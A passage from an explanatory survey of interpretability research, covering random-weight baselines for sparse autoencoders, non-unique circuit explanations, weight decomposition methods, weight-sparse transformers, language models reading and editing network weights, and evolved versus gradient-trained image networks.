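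The soft-frozen arrows are also less random than they sound, because they have room to learn. An arrow can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that direction. Two random arrows in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. The fully frozen arrows are a cleaner test, and they did much worse at editing but nearly as well at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good detection scores to the number of features. Some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance, and the test uses the best match. The error in the salmon study was similar.

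They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well with mostly wrong features.

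Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train all three baselines on the same data and put them through the same tests, repeating this from several random starts where possible. They also recommend looking at the gap on each test rather than giving a single pass or fail. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard collection of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The others were noisy, so a small gap between a trained SAE and a baseline may mean little.

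### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Running a tool on a random network can show whether it finds structure that isn't there. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would find the known structure of a chip. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple and Commodore computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip exactly and record everything it did. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip.

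Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording tested each transistor in turn this way, forcing it to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. By the usual reasoning, some of those 186 would be Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors.

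But the chip has no transistors specific to one game. Its parts perform simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use. Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 from one column to the next in binary addition, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture appears. Damaging the transistor would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. The experiment correctly shows that Donkey Kong can't start without this transistor, but testing only three programs doesn't justify naming the transistor after the game.

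Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly helped to set that brightness. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. One method correctly picked out activity that followed the chip's clock, and another correctly found that the instruction decoder influences certain other parts. Together, the results still didn't show what an engineering student learns about the chip, that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

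The chip is known to have an orderly design, so when similar methods find no order in a trained network, that is weak evidence that the network has none. Interpretability researchers can also control what a network processes, which Jonas and Kording chose not to do with the chip. They ran whole games because neuroscientists can seldom make a brain perform one simple operation at a time. They thought that damaging transistors would have taught them much more if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. The researchers who studied line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku had both advantages, since they could write text with lines of any length and knew that the model needed some way to count characters.

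Deleting part of a trained network can also make that part seem useless when it normally produces a behaviour, because other parts may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. On the chip, by contrast, faults in 44% of the transistors stopped every game.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

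If several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, several explanations of it may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. For example, if we know only that x + y = 10, neither x nor y is identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation.

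Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way.

| A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One procedure computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 when either is true. The two procedures always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

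Méloux and colleagues tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one small network. There are so many partly because activations are not simply 0 or 1. A neuron whose activation is A + B can have the value 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "A and B".

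They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures and looking for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with values from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. This test is stricter, but 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each procedure.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with procedures. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

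These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The circuit test only requires a circuit to be sufficient, while OpenAI's standard also requires it to be necessary. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model has far more to do, but it also has far more parts, and nobody can list all its possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

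They also discuss the possibility that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it helps people predict and control a network. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes this practical view, and treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions.

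This is a good answer when the explanations agree on everything anyone might want to know. Choosing between them is then like choosing between 3·ReLU(2x) and 1·ReLU(6x), which are the same function. But explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about a new input or the effect of deleting a particular neuron. Anyone who relies on an explanation to judge whether a model is safe needs to know about such disagreements. Researchers can also use them to design experiments that could rule out an explanation.

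### Controls for a claimed reading

Before claiming to have read something in a network's weights, researchers should run the same analysis on the same kind of network with random weights. The trained network should do clearly better than the random one, since even a random network can do better than chance. The right baseline depends on the claim. For example, a baseline that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the other weights tests whether the later layers add anything. The random weights should also be about as large as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised models resembled trained models more closely than the step-0 models did. An analysis that uses an SAE also needs a partly random SAE for comparison.

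The next control is to change the part in question and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. An equally large change elsewhere should have less effect. In a study of line breaking, researchers deleted the six dimensions that held the character count and, for comparison, six random dimensions. Some researchers also search for the deletions that would most damage their explanation. Even a successful intervention leaves other explanations possible, as the 159 matches in the XOR network show.

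An explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, preferably inputs for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. The account of line breaking passed a test like this when the marker @@ disrupted Haiku's count in an ordinary sentence. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would fail on a fourth game that needed the same carry.

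## Breaking weight matrices into working parts, and training networks with few weights

Neurons and SAE features divide up a network's activations. Explaining how the weights turn one set of activations into the next requires dividing up the weights too, but the parts of a weight matrix aren't marked. Some researchers look for a good way to split the weights of an existing network. Others train networks with so few weights that people can follow the connections one at a time.

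### Four ways to split one matrix

The table [[2, 1], [1, 2]] turns two activations, x₁ and x₂, into the outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. Each of these splits adds up to it exactly:

| Split | Parts |
|---|---|
| By rows | [[2, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, 2]] |
| By columns | [[2, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 2]] |
| By sum and difference | 1.5·[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + 0.5·[[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |
| Into three | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |

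The inputs this table receives might give a reason to prefer one split, though its four numbers don't. Suppose it only ever receives (1, 1) or (1, −1). In the split by sum and difference, the first part alone turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), and the second part alone produces the output for (1, −1). The split by rows needs both parts every time. But if the table only ever receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split by columns needs one part at a time and the split by sum and difference needs both.

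So the same weights can have different natural parts in networks that process different data. The parts also depend on the later layers, because a ReLU may discard some of what a part produces. A method for splitting weights has to account for both the data and the later layers.

### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into rank-one parts:

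W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each u and v is a list of numbers. A part multiplies the incoming activations by the corresponding numbers in v, sums the results, and adds u times that sum to the output. Each part therefore depends on one quantity and changes the output along one direction. For example, the part 1.5·[[1, 1], [1, 1]] computes x₁ + x₂ and adds 1.5 times that sum to both outputs. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the other parts. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, as in the three-part split above, so the method can also handle features in superposition.

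The researchers train the parts to meet four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded parts, in any combination, doesn't affect the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

A second network, trained together with the parts, estimates which parts each input needs.

The third requirement guards against invented parts. Adding a part P and its opposite, −P, to a split doesn't change the total. Removing both together leaves the output the same, but removing only P changes it, so researchers need to test different combinations of removals, not just remove all the unneeded parts at once. With 100 unneeded parts there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, even without counting partial removals, which is too many to try. An earlier version of the method sampled combinations at random. The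 new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the removals that change the output most, and training adjusts the parts until even these change it little.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and compared it with transcoders, which approximate a layer using a long list of features, much as an SAE rebuilds activations. With the standard training objectives, VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts. Its parts were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, and it was less likely to split one mechanism into several.

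The parts also usually span several attention heads, so a researcher who studied heads one at a time could easily miss what they do. To decide where to attend, a head applies its query weights to the current token and its key weights to the tokens so far. In one layer, a part of the query weights is active on some linking verbs, such as "is". It works with one part of the key weights to detect "it" followed by such a verb, which helps the model tell sentences like "it is raining" from sentences like "there is a problem". A second part of the key weights does mostly the same job.

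Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for choosing between "his" and "her" and for closing brackets. As a proof of concept, they rewrote by hand the parts the model uses to predict emotions, and the edit had the kind of effect they intended. This is better evidence that they understood the parts than a plausible label would be, because an edit based on a wrong account would probably have failed.

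VPD only works if a network uses just some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this, and they note that readers would first have to accept that real networks have such mechanisms. A network that used all its mechanisms on every input might still be orderly, but VPD couldn't split it into useful parts.

### Making a model write "import numpy as pd"

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) split only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leave the rest in Δ. During training, they also run the network on ordinary text with Δ in place. Without this step, the parts explained the chosen inputs well, but removing them also damaged the model's predictions on other text.

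Vigouroux and Sharkey first chose two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They ran the method on both lines together, in the model that Bushnaq's team had studied, and got 77 parts. When they ran it on each line separately, 69 of the 77 parts had a close match: 18 only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both.

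They then used a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights, excluding embeddings. Removing the parts specific to either "import numpy as np" or "import pandas as pd" erased that completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged. Each part reads along v and writes along u, so exchanging the u's of a numpy part and a pandas part should exchange the completions. They did this for two pairs of parts, adjusting the new parts for differences in strength. As they had predicted, the edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". It still wrote "np" and "pd" correctly in unrelated code.

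The swap is a better test than the deletion because the method hadn't trained the parts to make swapping work. Vigouroux and Sharkey concede that the swap was a fairly easy case, since the model had memorised two short phrases, and that editing general knowledge would be harder.

They also looked for everything the smaller model uses to process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 parts, compared with 9,972 in the whole model, using about 7% of the computation needed to split the whole model. A model made only of these parts predicted CSS much like the original, but on English text it mostly predicted "the". Some parts were surprisingly specialised, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, although the spaces look the same.

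It is less clear whether the full split finds the network's own parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it from a different random start, the two runs agreed only partly. The average similarity between a part and its closest match in the other run was about 0.5 (an angle of about 60°), for both reading and writing. Vigouroux and Sharkey found much stronger agreement between runs for the numpy and pandas lines. They also warn that if a network does the same job in two ways, either way alone can reproduce its output, so the method may miss the other. Nobody has solved this problem for the full split either.

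### Parts for a larger model

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to choose among the possible splits. Their method learns a list of features, as an SAE does, and pairs each feature with one part of the weights, which is switched on only when that feature is active. The features are trained to rebuild the activations, and the active parts to rebuild the weight matrix's output. VPD, by contrast, relies partly on changes in the network's final output, which are a much less direct guide to a matrix many layers earlier.

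They tested it on models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, but on only one matrix in each model. In one test, a language model was given four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and had to pick out the fifth. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, parts from the new method scored 0.62, while VPD's scored 0.20, the same as guessing. VPD's parts also overlapped much more. Of the tokens that activated either of two parts, an average of 44% activated both, compared with 3% for the new method.

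The new method does not require the parts to add up to the weights, or unneeded parts to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried such requirements but left them out because the results were mixed or worse. Omitting them may make the method practical for large models, but it also removes the protection against invented parts. Some independent evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where the method found parts matching a circuit that other researchers had already described. The circuit predicts "Mary" as the next word in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some of the parts detect that John's name has occurred twice, and others use this to direct attention away from his name.

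### Training with nearly all the weights at zero

OpenAI researchers tried to avoid the problem of splitting weights by training networks with very few of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept began at 100% and gradually fell until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. In a matrix connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, that leaves one incoming connection per neuron on average.

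They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or double quotation mark should close some text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. To remove a neuron or another small unit, they fixed its activation at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

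The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, so a person can trace them all. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model then predicts a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

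The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. The other 32 may do different jobs on different text. Gao and colleagues found that some parts of the circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as more tokens are added, so two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the complete model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

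The sparse models were much less efficient. Making a model sparser while keeping its total size the same made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was better in both respects, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

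They have some early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. If the translation is good enough, a researcher could study a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the ordinary one. But a good translation doesn't guarantee that both models compute their activations in the same way.

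### Small circuits that the network may not use

A replication in February 2026 found the same pattern of small circuits in sparse models trained on simple stories, though less clearly on one of its three tasks. It also found that searching for the smallest circuit could produce mechanisms that the network didn't use.

One test in the replication used a nonsense task. In the real task, the correct next word after an opening like "when Rita went home" is "she". The nonsense task instead required "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's, which no sensible model of English would predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 units, so the nonsense task was harder, but a faithful method shouldn't have found any circuit for it. Earlier work had found circuits that performed well on vision tasks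 in networks with random weights.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the shop, Mia urged him". A circuit can correctly choose "him" by matching Leo's gender, or by the shortcut of choosing the opposite of Mia's. The two methods give different answers if Mia is replaced with Samuel. The complete model was usually right in such cases, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut. But pruning often left a circuit that used only the shortcut, because every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman. Changing only the random starting point of the search could produce circuits that behaved completely differently on the new sentences.

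Some units also functioned differently after pruning removed the rest of the network. In the complete model, one attention head attended to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. This still worked because the remaining units carried a signal only at the name.

These results count against the pruning method, but not against training sparse networks. They may overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues' circuits, because the replication set removed activations to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked their three circuits by altering individual activations, and had used the bracket circuit to correctly predict a mistake by the complete model. Circuits that nobody has checked in these ways deserve less trust.

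Researchers who work on parameter decomposition replied that they had run into similar trouble. In a large network, someone can get nearly any result by choosing what to remove, because some removals cancel out. The researchers recommended removing random or deliberately damaging combinations, as VPD does. The search for damaging combinations also needs limits, because otherwise it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. They limit it by requiring the same set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

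A later workshop paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, studies individual weights without choosing a task. A language model writes a short account of when a single weight matters, and the researchers check it on text that the language model hasn't seen. Between 17 and 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 5 to 9% of the weights in two ordinary ones. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, though most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no account that passed.

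### Giving the weights to a language model

Language models can also try to read weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. Without running any code, Astra correctly named the games that four networks played. The researchers also reported that Astra could repair networks and write new ones.

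The games were easier to recognise than this may suggest. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) points out that each input stood for one square of the game board, and that Astra was given labels for the inputs that showed the player and those that showed moving objects. He mapped the largest weights in the first layer and thought people could recognise at least three of the games from the map. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller language model to interpret one of the networks.

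Reading a network's weights becomes unreliable when familiar clues are missing or misleading. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes, and rearranged its outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly worked out from the weights that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. But it took the class names from its memory of the usual order, where those positions belong to animals, so it called them animals when they were vehicles. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

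*Same Fix, Different Weights*, a replication with the same Claude model, found similarly mixed results. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when it had to identify which of several standard control problems a network had learned, in 47 of 56 attempts it named the problem that matched the network's number of inputs and outputs, whether or not that was right. Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

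With tools, Astra can do exact calculations that would be impractical by hand. In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark, where it could write and run programs, it solved all 448 problems whose answers depended only on the weights it was given. Nearly all its failures involved trained networks.

### How Astra stopped a model from going in circles

Takehi and colleagues' best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. Astra edited 0.016% of them, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. As well as using the weights, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of problems or texts. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that readers could easily confuse this experiment with the naming of games.

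On 93% of the problems, the small model repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked through Astra's records to explain the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing some productive reasoning and a version that repeated itself. It averaged the model's activations on each kind of text, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction u associated with looping.

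It then changed the matrices that two of the layers use to write to the residual stream. Each column w of such a matrix is the list of numbers that one neuron adds. Astra replaced w with

w − α(u · w)u

where u · w measures how much the column pushes towards looping. If u is (1, 0) and w is (2, 3), then α = 1 gives (0, 3), which removes the push. With α = 6, the result is (−10, 3), which pushes five times as strongly the other way.

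Astra chose the strength, α, by trial and error. The original model answered about 9% of practice problems correctly. Changing every column in both layers raised this to 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the direction mattered. Astra settled on α = 6 for the 64 columns in each layer that pushed most towards looping, which gave 55%. The change to each matrix has the form uvᵀ, like one of the parts in parameter decomposition.

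The edit removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored 44 to 52% with its long "thinking" mode switched off, which is the default. On a small Google model that seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Whether a successful edit shows understanding

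*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026), by ZhiW and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argues that Astra's edit is a form of activation steering, an existing technique that adds a fixed direction to a model's activations. In Astra's version, how strongly the direction is added depends on the current activations. Steering requires a useful direction, but not an explanation of how the weights produce the behaviour.

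Other edits fixed the same fault in different places. Barry used an ordinary optimisation program to choose the columns and strengths, searching for small changes that would push looping text away from u but barely affect productive text. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude changed how the model chose its next token. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to train a small number of weights and found that the most important changes amounted to adding a constant.

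| Who or what made the edit | What changed | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 64 columns in each of two layers | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Barry's optimisation program | 8 columns in each of the same layers | 7.0% to 51.7% |
| Claude | The scale of the final activations and the scores of two tokens | 6.7% to 58.1% |
| Syed's gradient training | Mainly nearly constant activations in the first three layers | 15.4% to between 39.0 and 45.5%, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens |

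The scores don't rank the edits, because the tests differed. If all these edits work, the success of any one is weak evidence about where the fault came from. Claude's edit raised the score of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, which could help regardless of what caused the loops. It also made the choice of tokens more random, and that change alone raised the test score to about 21%. Syed got a better result by combining a weaker version of his edit with Astra's than by using either edit alone, so the two were probably not just different ways of making the same change.

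An editor can also replace a mechanism without understanding it. Astra repaired a network that drove a car in a simple game by changing 3.5% of its weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. This shows that the new weights work, but not that Astra knew what the old ones did. In the replication, Claude repaired networks for a different car and a lunar lander. Both edited networks implemented controllers known from textbooks, so knowing how to perform the task may have been enough to make the repair.

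The numpy and pandas swap is better evidence of understanding, though on a much smaller matter. Vigouroux and Sharkey said which parts of the weights linked each phrase to its completion, and predicted the specific mistake that swapping them would cause. The model's output on other text hardly changed. Predicting a higher test score is less specific, and researchers can reach one by trial and error without a correct explanation.

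A fair comparison for Astra's edit would keep the trials but remove the supposed insight. Barry came close to this by replacing Astra's looping direction with one from a simple program that detects repetition. His optimisation program then scored 47.8%, compared with 51.7% with Astra's direction. ZhiW found that Astra's short, invented texts gave a much better direction than the small model's own reasoning did. Astra's useful contribution therefore seems to have been mostly a good idea of what looping looks like in text, and much less an explanation of how the weights cause it.

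## One skull image, two networks: evolved and trained

Many sets of weights can give a network the same outputs, and some may be better organised than others. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but whose internal neurons behave very differently. People bred one over many generations by choosing pictures they liked, and gradient descent trained the other to copy the result. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models may be more like the trained copy, and that this could make them worse at learning and inventing than their test scores suggest.

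### Networks that draw one picture

Each network is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which converts a pixel's position into a colour. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates (x and y), its distance from the centre and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the only picture it can draw.

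The picture therefore shows everything the network does. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel likewise shows everything that neuron does. Nobody could make such a picture for a language model, because there are too many possible texts.

CPPNs mix several activation functions, while most networks use one. A sine produces repeating stripes. The bell-shaped function 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the same value at x and −x, so the left and right halves of the picture match if later neurons get their horizontal information only from a neuron that applies this function to x.

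The skull came from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and chose one or more as parents. The software made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' weights and sometimes adding a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. The underlying algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and lets them grow.

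Picbreeder set no target, and visitors often chose whichever images looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared by chance between steps 20 and 36. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth also appeared before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited both the symmetry and the pattern. The process was closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, since people chose the parents.

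### The trained copy

Gradient descent works poorly on the irregular wiring of evolved networks. Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network's original wiring random weights and tried three times to train it to redraw the skull, but training got stuck each time. So they rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same calculation, with extra neurons to carry values through layers that the original connections skipped. They then gave a second network the same layers and functions but random weights. After 100,000 training steps on all 65,536 pixels, it reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

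In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some neurons show the overall shape of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. The neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures because many of them just pass a pattern on. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the image match only in the final output.

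Kumar and colleagues also ran what they call weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. They found that changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the skull. The sweeps in the paper are meant to show each network at its best, and the researchers published all the others online.

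A much smaller example shows how two networks can compute the same thing but respond differently to a change:

c·|x|  and  a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x)

With all three weights at 1, both networks output 2 at x = 2 and at x = −2. Raising c to 1.5 raises the first network's output to 3 at both points. Raising a to 1.5 raises the second network's output to 3 at x = 2 but leaves it at 2 at x = −2, because that network has a separate weight for each half.

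The second network is "fractured" in Kumar and colleagues' sense because it uses two separate mechanisms where one would do. A network is "entangled" if things that should vary independently affect one another. When they trained a network to reproduce an apple from Picbreeder, a weight that changed the background colour also changed the colour of the stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent concepts apart. In the evolved network for the apple, one weight only swings the stem from side to side. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations.

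Kumar and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the trained network's disorganisation. The unusual mixture of activation functions did not cause it, because networks that used only ReLU were disorganised too. The trained network might also be organised in combinations of neurons, which single neurons wouldn't reveal. Plotting the combinations that accounted for most of the variation made the network look only slightly tidier. Varying random combinations of weights still produced meaningful changes in the evolved network's image and distortions in the trained network's.

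The random sweeps are better evidence about symmetry than about separate parts. Any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is symmetric, so a network full of symmetric neurons will show symmetry in whatever direction the researchers choose. If the trained network had a few well-organised directions, a random sweep would mix them with the others and could easily miss them.

Even so, the comparison fits poorly with Hasson and colleagues' view that any rule in a network is a by-product of its data. These two networks have the same layers and give almost the same output for every input, so the difference in their organisation must come from how they got their weights.

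### Selection, targets and taste

The two networks' histories differ in several ways, any of which could matter. The evolved network came from selection rather than gradient descent, and it had no fixed target. People guided its evolution, and its structure grew as it evolved.

A 2011 experiment helps separate the first two. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, also one of Kumar's co-authors, ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and without people to guide it. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. Selection alone is therefore not enough to produce a compact network. Extra neurons may mean duplicated mechanisms, but size is only indirect evidence of fracture. The experiment both added a target and removed the people, so it can't show which change mattered.

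The people choosing the pictures may have contributed a great deal. People tend to like symmetry, so they would have favoured it early. They also saw randomly altered versions of their chosen pictures in every generation, and if most alterations ruined a picture, they had little to choose from among its descendants. Breeding therefore favoured networks that still produce good pictures when their weights change, which is what a weight sweep measures. Gradient descent applied no such pressure, because its loss measured only the picture that the current weights produced.

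Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the people with vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text. The models chose parents for 20 generations, published a picture and could branch from one another's work. The researchers, including Kumar, then swept the weights of one skull the models had bred. The result was intermediate, in that the skull changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight had a clear meaning such as opening the mouth.

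Earle and colleagues name two confounds. Their skull came from NEAT, while the trained copy came from gradient descent on fixed wiring, and it was also a cruder picture than the original. They told the models to evolve images of familiar objects, so the search had a loose goal. Their choice of sweeps may also have hidden some meaningful weights, because they displayed the weights that changed the most pixels, and a weight that only opens a small mouth changes few.

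### Organising a network with gradient descent

If gradients themselves cause fracture, changing the wiring or the loss should not prevent it. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wiring. They kept the connection pattern of an evolved network in its layered form, randomised the other weights and trained the network with a common variant of gradient descent. Many of the hidden neurons became symmetric, although the network was less organised than the original. Some of the organisation therefore seems to depend on the wiring that evolution produced.

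They also got partly organised networks without any evolved wiring. They started with a densely connected network, repeatedly removed one of any two neurons with very similar pictures, and retrained what was left. For the skull, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearly symmetric neurons. Standard pruning methods that kept a similar number of weights did not produce this symmetry. Picbreeder's networks grew while these shrank, so growth can't be the only route to organisation. But the method was fragile, working for the skull with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

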